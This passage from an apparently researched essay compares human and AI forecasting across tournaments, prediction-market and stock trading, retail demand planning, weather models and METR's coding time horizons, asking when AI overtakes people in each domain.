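Both tests were backtests, and the 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each with five forecast dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 unrelated questions would. Market prices also aren't purely human forecasts, because AI systems trade on these markets. Still, this is some of the best evidence that forecasting in 2025 was in a cyborg period, at least for teams in which a formula combines the human and AI forecasts.

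Human forecasts can also help AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which language models became 17–28% more accurate when given the median human forecast. That gain is relative to the models' accuracy without the human forecast, so it doesn't show that they then beat the human median.

### Whether AI errors spread to people

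Combining forecasts helps less when forecasters make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. At that level, averaging all three helps little more than averaging 1.2 equally good forecasters with unrelated errors.

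Unpredictable events can't explain all of this. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084, about half the models' average of 0.175, so at least half of the models' squared error came from mistakes or missing information that the crowd largely avoided. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably memorised left the correlation almost unchanged.

Forecasts from repeated runs of one system differ even less than forecasts from different companies' models. In Bridgewater's tests, averaging ten forecasts cut the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114, which implies an error correlation of about 0.96 between runs.

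If forecasters rely on AI, their errors could become more like its errors. That would shorten the cyborg period by raising *ρ*, even if AI made each forecaster more accurate. To check for this, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts from before and after the launch. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, the crowd had moved only about 2% of the way towards the models, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%.

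This is very weak evidence that AI errors don't spread. Spiro estimates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. The later forecasts were also the first recorded after 1 February 2023, two months after the launch. Few people would have built AI into their forecasting by then, and the test can't show what has happened since doing so became routine.

Spiro also compared human and AI biases by subject. Before ChatGPT, both overestimated the chance of Yes most on questions about technology, and their biases across five subjects had a correlation of 0.87. The models could have learned these biases from human writing. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five subjects, the change could easily be due to chance.

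### Superforecasters plus AI

Good Judgment argues that "the answer is Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". Warren Hatch, who speaks for the company, told the *New York Times* that machines are backward-looking by definition, so humans can still contribute when data is sparse and conditions are changing. His description fits SAGE's statistical models better than it fits current bots, which can read the morning's news, and people also have to reason from the past.

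A better argument for Good Judgment's position is that the best AI systems and the superforecasters are almost level on ForecastBench, so combining them could still improve accuracy. But a second AI could replace the superforecasters in that combination, usually at far lower cost. Superforecasters are therefore worth paying for only if their errors differ more from the first AI's than the second AI's do, or if they know things the first AI can't find out.

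There seems to be no published experiment that pairs superforecasters or Metaculus's Pros with current AI systems, and Good Judgment's article doesn't report one. The existing studies used students, online recruits or older AI. Superforecasters might avoid the mistakes that ordinary people make when they edit AI forecasts, as the skilled forecasters in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition seemed to, but nobody has shown this with a language model.

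A proper test would give the same new questions to superforecasters alone, to AI alone and to superforecasters who can see the AI's forecast. A formula could then combine the first two sets of forecasts with almost no extra work. Metaculus could already combine the Pros' and bots' forecasts from its past contests this way, although the result would understate the value of unaided humans if the Pros had used AI.

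People can also contribute without forecasting. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, suggests that building and evaluating bots may become an important human task. Someone who improves a bot's search method can improve its answers to thousands of questions, but in experiments that compare people, AI and teams, all of that improvement would count as the AI's.

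## Trading and prediction markets

In a tournament, a forecast of 60% scores well if 60% is about right, but a trader with the same forecast can't expect to profit if the contract already costs 60 cents. Traders profit from their forecasts only when the price is wrong, and the price already reflects what other traders know.

That makes trading harder than a tournament, but it is also more forgiving in some ways, because traders choose their own questions and can win by being faster, cheaper or more thorough than others without being more accurate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Foresight Arena* that profit is also a poor measure of accuracy. A trader with good probabilities can lose money through bad timing or badly sized bets, and one who bets heavily on near-certain events can show a profit without any insight.

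An AI could beat the market without forecasting better than the best people. Alexander thinks the best human superforecasters probably beat the stock market too, which would explain why hedge funds such as Bridgewater keep trying to hire them.

### How an equally accurate bot can earn more

Suppose that in one prediction market out of ten, a contract costs 50 cents when the event's true chance is 55%. A human and a bot are equally good at spotting these markets, and each can bet $200 on one before the price moves. The $200 buys 400 contracts, which pay out $220 on average, for a gain of $20.

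The human spends four hours on each market and covers 10 a week, while the bot covers 500 a week at $1 each.

| Over 50 weeks | Human | Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Markets researched | 500 | 25,000 |
| Bets placed | 50 | 2,500 |
| Expected winnings | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of research | 2,000 hours | $25,000 |
| Chance of losing money, ignoring the human's time | 20% | Under 1% |

After paying for its research, the bot earns 25 times as much as the human with the same accuracy. Its results are also steadier, because luck averages out over 2,500 bets.

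The bot's profit depends heavily on costs, though. At $8 a question, which is what FutureSearch's AI cost Alexander, the research would cost $200,000 and the bot would lose a large amount of money. The gap between buying and selling prices also reduces profit. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 2–5 cents in many prediction markets. If a five-cent gap made the bot pay 52.5 cents instead of 50, it would lose about $1,200 over the year.

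### The reported winners

Alexander reports that an AI belonging to Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, puts the figure at roughly $1.9 million and adds that this happened before Preseen was a company. Neither account is independent, because Alexander heard the story from Summer and Agarwal led Preseen's first funding round.

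The claim is more plausible than it sounds. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of their account on each would typically turn $35 into $1.9 million after about 2,200 bets, or ten a day. But the last bets would be nearly $200,000 each, far more than a small market can absorb, so the later gains probably came from larger markets, a bigger edge or many bets at once.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain how $35 became $1.9 million. In a fair market, a trader without skill has at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of doing this, whatever the betting strategy, because the average final balance can't be more than $35. If hundreds of thousands of people made small bets, a few might still manage it, and those are the ones we would hear about. But Summer's bot also came first out of 164 in Metaculus's bot tournament in fall 2025, which is separate evidence of skill.

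The profits also can't keep growing at that rate. When Alexander asked whether another seven months would multiply the money as much again, the founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes how the company's AI agents forecast the future cash flows of every company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. On 5 August 2025 FutureSearch used the forecasts to build a portfolio that bet on the most undervalued companies and against the most overvalued ones, balanced by industry. By May 2026 the portfolio had returned 21% a year beyond what market movements would explain, a measure called alpha. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by how much returns vary, was 3.1.

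Over nine months, a Sharpe ratio that high is about 2.7 standard errors above zero, and a portfolio chosen without skill would do as well only about once in 300 tries. But companies publicise their successes, and if 100 companies without any skill each built one such portfolio, the chance that at least one did this well would be 30%. The actual portfolio was also only on paper, and real trades would have incurred costs, including fees for borrowing the shares to bet against.

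*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes another paper trading account, which gained 34.5% between March and August 2026 while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did. It ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain isn't clearly due to the language models in the system.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts it takes to rule out luck. If a forecaster says *p*, the price is *b* and the true chance is *q*, the forecaster's lead over the price in squared error has a variance of:

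4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

When *p* equals *b*, this is zero, because a forecaster who copies the price always ties with it. For events with an even chance and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 points, detecting a true lead of 0.02 Brier points takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about 1,400. If its owner published the forecasts, a bot that bets on hundreds of markets a week could provide enough data to detect such a lead within months.

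### Contests with live prices

AI has done much worse in public trading contests. Zhang and colleagues gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15–45 minutes without human help. For the last month they also traded real money on Polymarket.

| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket |
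|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | No trades |

Trading costs can't be the whole explanation, since the model that traded the least on Kalshi lost the most. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model's first bet on a market strongly predicted its final result, while the amount of research it did made no clear difference.

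The models may have lost less on Polymarket because they could search the whole site for good bets, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets. Polymarket's prices may also have been easier to trade against, and Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Some models also made very few trades on Polymarket, which limits losses as well as gains.

The contest also shows how misleading a short record can be. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on Kalshi on 6 February and down 20% a month later. The share of winning bets is also a poor guide to profit, because someone who buys contracts at 10 cents needs to win only one in ten to break even. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled bets and lost money, while GLM-4.7 won 11% and almost broke even.

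Stock trading contests have similar problems. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in three live markets and found that most had poor returns and weak risk control. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ranks 21 models by profit. If all 21 were equally skilled and had independent luck, the winner would still typically finish about 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that most tests of LLM trading agents last hours or days. It describes a much larger trial in early 2026, in which 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. All the accounts ran on the same model, so a large profit in the best one would be evidence of luck or good instructions from its owner, not of a better model.

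AI models without current news are much less accurate than market prices, even when they don't have to trade. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 208 resolved questions from Manifold, where people bet play money. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than always answering 50%. The market price in August 2025, when the newest models' training ended, scored 0.132.

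Some of the models had older training data than that, which put their average at a disadvantage. But each model also did worse than the market price on the date its own training ended, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Weighting the models by a formula fitted to older questions improved the score on 94 newer questions from 0.313 to 0.241, still barely better than a 50% guess. Douven's models couldn't search the web, so the study is weak evidence about bots that can.

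*Foresight Arena* also has a leaderboard on which some AI agents trail the market, but its scores are simulated, so they are not evidence about real models.

AI's contest losses are compatible with the winning records because the losers were mostly general models with simple tools, while Preseen and FutureSearch built specialised systems. ForecastBench's market questions show a similar divide between plain models and specialised systems.

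### When a learning algorithm beats human traders

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model that helps explain when AI should make money. In each round of trading, an asset pays an unknown amount *v*. Every human trader gets a private, imprecise clue about *v*, while AI traders see only the price *p*. Other people trade at random, which makes the price a noisier guide to the asset's value.

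A trader who buys *x* units earns:

(*v* − *p*)*x* − (*γ*/2)*x*²

The last term is a trading cost that rises with the square of the order size. A trader who expects the asset to pay *E* should buy (*E* − *p*)/*γ* units, for an expected profit of (*E* − *p*)²/(2*γ*). A trader whose estimate always equals the price therefore earns nothing.

The AI traders learn by trial and error: each tries different rules for how much to buy at each price and increasingly favours those that made money. Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the AI traders end up with the same rule, the best one for somebody who sees only prices.

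How well the AI does then depends on how sophisticated the human traders are. The most sophisticated combine their own clue with what the price reveals about other people's clues. They always earn more than the AI because they know everything it knows and more. They also trade less aggressively than their clues would justify, which leaves less for the AI to exploit.

The least sophisticated humans use their own clue correctly but ignore what they could learn from the price. The AI beats them only if there is little random trading and the clues are of middling quality. Humans do better with very good clues because they use them directly, while very poor clues leave too little information in the price for the AI to learn from. In the paper's example, the traders are 30% sophisticated humans, 30% unsophisticated humans and 40% AI. When the asset's payoff has a standard deviation of 1, the AI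 can win at some levels of clue quality if random trading has a standard deviation below 0.15, but it always loses if that figure is above 0.3.

As more AI traders adopt a successful rule, their own orders move the price against them, and each trader's profit falls towards zero. Preseen's founder described something like this happening on Kalshi. Machine-learning models that predict the S&P 500 a day ahead also seem to have lost much of their edge. *Profitability of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting the S&P 500 Index* tested fifteen of them on past data and found that the best earned up to 24% a year more than expected in 1970–1987 but only 9% in 1988–2024, before trading costs.

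The assumption that AI has no private clues is much too strict for current systems. Preseen collects procurement records, satellite images and diplomatic flight patterns, according to Agarwal. If few other traders use that data, Preseen's AI has private clues and could beat even sophisticated humans. But people with inside information would still have an advantage. FutureSearch's tool for finding mispriced contracts on Kalshi leaves out markets where the company fears that insiders know more.

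### Analysts and machines

Predicting company results involves a lot of reading, which suits AI. FutureSearch estimates that using AI to analyse the whole S&P 500 one time cost at least $10,000, and that the same work would take expert analysts at least 1,000 hours. At those figures, the AI is cheaper than any analyst who costs more than $10 an hour. FutureSearch also tentatively concludes that accuracy in this work comes mostly from research rather than judgment. Its reason is that most of the text its AI processed was about companies' current situation, but the amount of text a system reads doesn't show what makes it accurate.

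It is hard to compare AI fairly with professional analysts. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an "AI analyst" that researchers built from 170 public variables, such as interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' earnings calls. They trained it on market data from 1980 to 1990, then gave it the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds. This kind of test favours the AI because it applies modern methods to decisions that many managers made without them. The merger forecasts that beat market prices were not compared with those of human specialists.

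Metaculus's Market Pulse contest compares people and bots more directly, because everyone answers the same questions, on subjects such as stock market volatility and the quarterly revenues of large technology companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Preseen's bot beat every human. Agarwal says it won by a wide margin and calls it the first bot to win a Metaculus tournament against a field of humans.

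In July, Alexander guessed, partly because of that win, that bots led slightly in finance and humans led elsewhere. The next results suggested the opposite. In mid-November, FutureSearch listed a human, MarcosO, as the leader of the third-quarter Market Pulse with 1,457 points. FutureSearch's bot had 1,363, more than any human except MarcosO. A bot led the general Metaculus Cup that summer.

One contest is too little evidence that humans have retaken the lead in finance, just as it was too little for Alexander's claim. Alexander also called the two sides too close to tell apart, and the newer results support that judgement better than they support the split. Agarwal, who had good reason to play up the bots, wrote in July that human forecasters still had an overall edge, which might last another year or two.

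### Which stage trading is in

Kulveit and Hadshar thought in 2023 that trading was arguably in a cyborg period. Whether that is true in late 2026 probably depends on the size of the market.

Small prediction markets may already be in the AI period by Gavenčiak's budget test. In the worked example, each dollar of AI research brings in $2 of winnings, while an hour of human research brings in 50 cents, so it makes sense to spend the whole research budget on AI even though the AI is no more accurate than the human. In markets like these, the AI period can begin before AI is more accurate than the best humans.

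Large markets look more like a cyborg period, in which people and AI forecast better together than either does alone. In Bridgewater's tests, adding the price on heavily traded markets improved the AI's forecasts, so traders still knew something the AI didn't. People also decide which markets a system should avoid and how much money to risk. The models in Zhang and colleagues' contest made most of those choices themselves and lost money, though better systems might not need people to make them.

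None of these trading records compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, so we can't tell how much the people contribute. Prices will also become a worse measure of human ability as bots do more of the trading, so an AI that beats the market price a few years from now may mostly be beating other AIs.

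## Demand, weather and other operational forecasts

Medicine, company planning and weather forecasting had formulas and computer models long before anyone built a forecasting bot. Researchers have scored people and machines on the same cases in these fields for decades, so the fields are a good place to look for the three stages.

### Formulas that matched experts in 1954

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty comparisons of experts with simple formulas. The tasks included predicting students' grades and whether parolees would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in almost every study.

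Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish clinical from mechanical prediction by how each combines information. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over and may discuss it with colleagues, while mechanical prediction applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to the same facts. Those facts can include an interviewer's ratings, so people may still supply some of the inputs to a mechanical prediction.

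Later studies mostly agreed with Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6–16%. The two were roughly level in the rest. A tie favours the formula under the budget test, because running it costs almost nothing.

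Formulas therefore overtook human forecasters on some tasks at least seventy years ago, so no single date can cover all machines and all predictions. Like a chess engine, though, each formula did only one job, so this is weaker evidence about general-purpose language models.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a high chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we know that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so we should ignore its prediction. But people may see such exceptions where there aren't any, and we can check whether they do in thousands of company sales forecasts.

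### Planners who adjust the computer's forecast

Many companies forecast demand in two steps. Software projects each product's future sales from its past sales, then staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production meet to adjust the forecasts for factors the software doesn't account for, such as a coming promotion.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies to see whether judgmental adjustments improve accuracy. On average, they did in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy, and downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones.

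*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports a sample of 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products at four companies. Three were manufacturers of medicines, food and household products, which forecast monthly and adjusted 61–92% of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and adjusted about a tenth. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after adjustment, excluding the most extreme cases.

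| Adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| Retailer, upward | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% |
| Retailer, downward | 41% | 29% | 25% | 21% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error but raised the average, so a minority of them must have produced large errors. The retailer's upward adjustments roughly doubled both.

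The percentages exaggerate the difference between upward and downward adjustments, because forecasts that are too high look worse than forecasts that are too low by the same number of units. If a company forecasts 100 sales and makes 50, its error is 100%, but if it forecasts 50 and makes 100, its error is 50%. But upward adjustments also did worse on a measure without this flaw, the share that moved the forecast in the right direction.

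### Why small and upward adjustments hurt

A planner's adjustment to a computer's forecast reduces the error only if sales differ from that forecast in the direction the planner expected, and by more than half the size of the adjustment. If the computer forecasts 100 units and a planner raises this to 160 for a promotion, the change helps only if sales exceed 130.

An adjustment in the wrong direction adds its full size to the error, while one in the right direction can remove at most its full size. If planners get the direction right with probability *q*, and this doesn't depend on the exact size of the change, the average reduction in error is at most:

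(2*q* − 1) × size of the adjustment

The table applies this formula to the shares that Fildes and colleagues found. "Small" means smaller than the median adjustment in the same direction at that company.

| Adjustment | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer | Most it could help, manufacturers | Most it could help, retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small upward | 55% | 36% | 10% of its size | −28% |
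| Large upward | 74% | 61% | 48% | 22% |
| Small downward | 63% | 77% | 26% | 54% |
| Large downward | 79% | 82% | 58% | 64% |

The retailer would have done better to reverse its small upward adjustments than to make them. Small adjustments probably reflect weak evidence, since unsure forecasters tend to hedge. Earlier experiments also found that people see patterns in random ups and downs. In one experiment, participants kept adjusting even when a display showed that their adjustments were losing them money.

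Optimism explains much of the harm from upward adjustments. At the retailer, half of these adjustments went in the wrong direction and another third went too far, so 83% of the raised forecasts were too high. The computer's forecast had not been too low for the typical product whose forecast planners raised, but it had been about 22% too high for the typical product whose forecast they lowered, so there was a real error to correct. Planners who lower a forecast are also going against their own optimism, so they probably have better evidence.

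At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed a wrong one were also in the wrong direction, and the share was 43% for upward adjustments. This weakens the explanation that planners foresaw real events but expected them a period too early, because their next adjustment should then usually have been right.

Downward adjustments at these companies fit a cyborg period, while the retailer's upward adjustments fit the AI period. The same staff made both kinds of adjustment in the same meetings, so the stage can depend on the type of case as well as the domain.

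A larger analysis gives less reason to think that planners have useful knowledge. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and thought they often responded to irrelevant cues. Using a formula to correct the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, so part of what the planners contributed was useful after this correction.

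### Better software

The retailer's software was also poor. For products whose forecasts the planners lowered, the software's average error was 41%, and their adjustments reduced it to 29%. Assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's would have given an error of 25%. People can improve a bad forecast a lot without special knowledge, and their contribution may disappear when the company buys better software.

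The M5 competition of 2020 showed how much forecasting programs had improved. Its 5,507 teams forecast four weeks of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. The winner was an undergraduate who averaged several models built with LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. According to the organisers' report, *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), the winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best standard method. That method was a form of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past sales and gives recent ones more weight. The companies that Fildes and colleagues studied used similar software.

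Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best standard method, so machine learning did not guarantee a better forecast. The top 50 teams cut the error by 40% on average for Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products. Planners mostly adjust forecasts for individual products, where a 3% fall in error would barely change whether they can improve on the machine's forecast. The competition had no human planners, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors they could have corrected.

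Newer methods have not clearly displaced decision trees. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared LightGBM, which uses decision trees, with several kinds of neural network on data from four retailers. One of the networks was a "world model", which tracks the state of each product and updates it as prices and promotions change. Averaging the world model's forecasts with LightGBM's gave a lower error than either alone in 22 of 27 comparisons, without any help from a planner.

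LightGBM was the more accurate of the two on heavily promoted products. The models in this study received the price and promotion plan as data, so a planner who knew about a promotion would only have to make sure it was in the plan.

Products that weren't in the training data were harder to forecast. LightGBM's forecasts for them were in some cases only two thirds of actual sales, while the world model's stayed within 11%. Both models had some recent sales to work from, so the test doesn't cover new product launches, where a person's judgement may matter most.

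General time-series models can forecast a series they were not trained on. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that they match or beat traditional methods, with the largest gains on seasonal series. On one set of network traffic data, the best model had an error of 17% at the shortest horizon, compared with 22% for a standard statistical method. On a fund that tracks the S&P 500, every method had nearly the same error one step ahead, including one that mostly repeats the last price.

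### Language models in the planner's role

A language model can also do the second step and adjust another program's forecast, but the early results were unimpressive. In *Human vs Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023) gave 123 people and five language models the same retail forecasting tasks. GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing were about as accurate as the people, and the other three models were worse. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions. These models are now several generations old.

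*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at the travel company Trip.com. A general time-series model forecasts daily ticket sales, and a language model looks for reasons to adjust the result. The language model can't alter past data or the original forecast, and it must record evidence for each adjustment.

The researchers tested the system on one Chinese air route. Before the Spring Festival of 2026, the time-series model predicted that sales would continue at their usual level. The language model found that sales had collapsed on the matching lunar dates the previous year and used those figures instead. This cut the average error over the holiday by 88%. The error was also 80% lower than that of Prophet, an older program that had been given the holiday dates.

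This was a broken-leg case, and the system handled it without human help. But the original forecast was easy to beat because the time-series model had no information about the holiday. A fixed rule that copied the figures from last year's festival would have done nearly as well as the language model. Over a longer period of 126 days with four holidays, the system's average error was 186, about the same as Prophet's 183. Liao and colleagues didn't compare the system with human planners.

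Language models may be worse at noticing when something is missing. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) tested whether they could spot unreasonable sales forecasts in made-up data. All the models had the most trouble with forecasts that showed no rise for an upcoming promotion, even though past promotions had raised sales. A planner who missed this would leave the shop short of stock. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to check that a system can find the relevant event before removing the person who would have mentioned it.

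*TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer JD.com in which staff write down their plans and experience in ordinary language. The forecasting model then makes the adjustment, learning from later sales how much weight to give these descriptions. This should reduce the effect of planners' optimism, because the model can learn that a "major promotion" usually sells less than its name suggests.

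The system was 18–19% more accurate than JD.com's older one, but the text accounted for little of this. Removing the text reduced the gain in daily accuracy at local warehouses from 19.4% to 18.0%, so accuracy was only about 1.2% higher with the text than without it. Some of that may come from product descriptions rather than from what staff know. The benefit could be much larger than this average for the few products with an unusual event coming up. The system's overall gains were smallest for new products, at 9% nationally and 11% locally.

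JD.com needs more than 100 million forecasts a day, which also limits what people can do. Checking each one for a second would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts. For most products, the only alternative to a machine's forecast is none at all, however much a skilled planner could add.

### Weather

Weather services have used computer models since the 1950s. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move, while learned models find patterns in decades of past weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) tested Google DeepMind's learned model, GraphCast, against the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, up to ten days ahead.

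The European Centre put its own learned model into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The learned model depends partly on the physics-based system, which helps to produce the estimate of current weather that the learned model starts from.

Learned weather models can lead on most measures and still do worse than physics-based models on rare extremes, when forecasts matter most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the European Centre's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and other learned models. The learned models tended to underestimate how far a record would be broken, probably because their training data contained nothing as extreme.

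This is a contest between two kinds of machine, and human forecasters have long worked from the output of both kinds of model or from statistical corrections to it. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, measured what they added at a US government centre:

- For rainfall of at least an inch on the next day, forecasters improved on two American models by 20–40% and on the European model by 5–15%.
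- For extreme rainfall of three inches, they helped most at short lead times.
- For maximum temperatures several days ahead, they improved on a standard statistical forecast, and generally by a large amount when they changed it by at least 8°F.

As with product sales, large changes to the temperature forecast helped most. But the forecasters did not beat the best automated forecasts available at about the same time, which combined many model runs and corrected them for bias and local detail. A formula could therefore add much of what people added to a single model.

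Forecasters improved on single models for about two decades, which looks like a long cyborg period, but the same records look like the end of one when we compare forecasters with the best automated forecasts. The length of a cyborg period depends on which machine we compare people with, and using an outdated machine makes it look longer. These measurements also predate learned models, so they don't show how much forecasters add to the current ones.

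### Reasons to keep people involved

Accuracy is a good reason to keep people involved when they know something nobody has recorded. A planner may hear that a supplier's workers are about to strike, or a forecaster may see a storm developing differently from the model's forecast. Such cases justify a few large adjustments, but not the food manufacturer's practice of adjusting 92% of forecasts.

Many adjustments may have had purposes other than accuracy. In an earlier survey that Fildes and colleagues cite, 92% of the product managers at a multinational company thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts. Another survey found that about 70% of American respondents preferred to forecast too low. A company that loses more from unsold stock than from empty shelves has good reason to order cautiously, but it would do better to reduce the order than the forecast, because nobody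 can tell a deliberately low forecast from a mistaken one.

People also need to agree on a plan and answer for it. The sales and production departments have to work from the same number, and a manager may refuse to act on a forecast that nobody can explain. At a weather service, someone has to decide whether a forecast of heavy rain justifies telling a town to evacuate, which depends on the harm a false alarm would do as well as the chance of a flood. People could keep these jobs long after they stop improving the forecasts, so human approval of a forecast is poor evidence that its domain is still in the cyborg period.

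## Coding as a comparison

Researchers have measured AI's progress in coding more closely than in almost any other skilled work outside forecasting. They have tested AI alone on tasks of known difficulty, timed programmers with and without AI, and checked AI's output against real workplace standards. These results help show whether the three stages come at different times in different kinds of work.

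### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve like this one:

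chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the AI's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is two hours and *β* is 1, the AI succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

AI can reliably complete one coding task and consistently fail at another that takes people about as long. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

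METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025. By November 2026, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures come from an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks. METR's previous tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

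The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of estimating human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, horizons grow by that much in about four months. Equal jumps in the horizon also may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

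A time horizon also doesn't mark the point where AI overtakes people, because it leaves out how often people fail. METR averages only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including failed ones would raise the AI horizons by 28–47%.

### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure beyond software. In software, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

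In an early version of the comparison, software, contest mathematics and science questions had roughly similar horizons, while the horizon for operating ordinary computer programs was about 100 times shorter. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings, which is a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months and almost four years if it doubles every seven. Domains can therefore reach the same horizon years apart even when AI improves at the same rate in all of them.

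This supports domain-by-domain overtaking, but a short horizon partly reflects how quickly people do the tasks. Someone can click through a few menus in a minute, so even an AI that fails only at long sequences of clicks will have a short horizon. The measure also doesn't carry over well to forecasting, because a person can spend five minutes or three days on the same question.

### Programmers with and without AI

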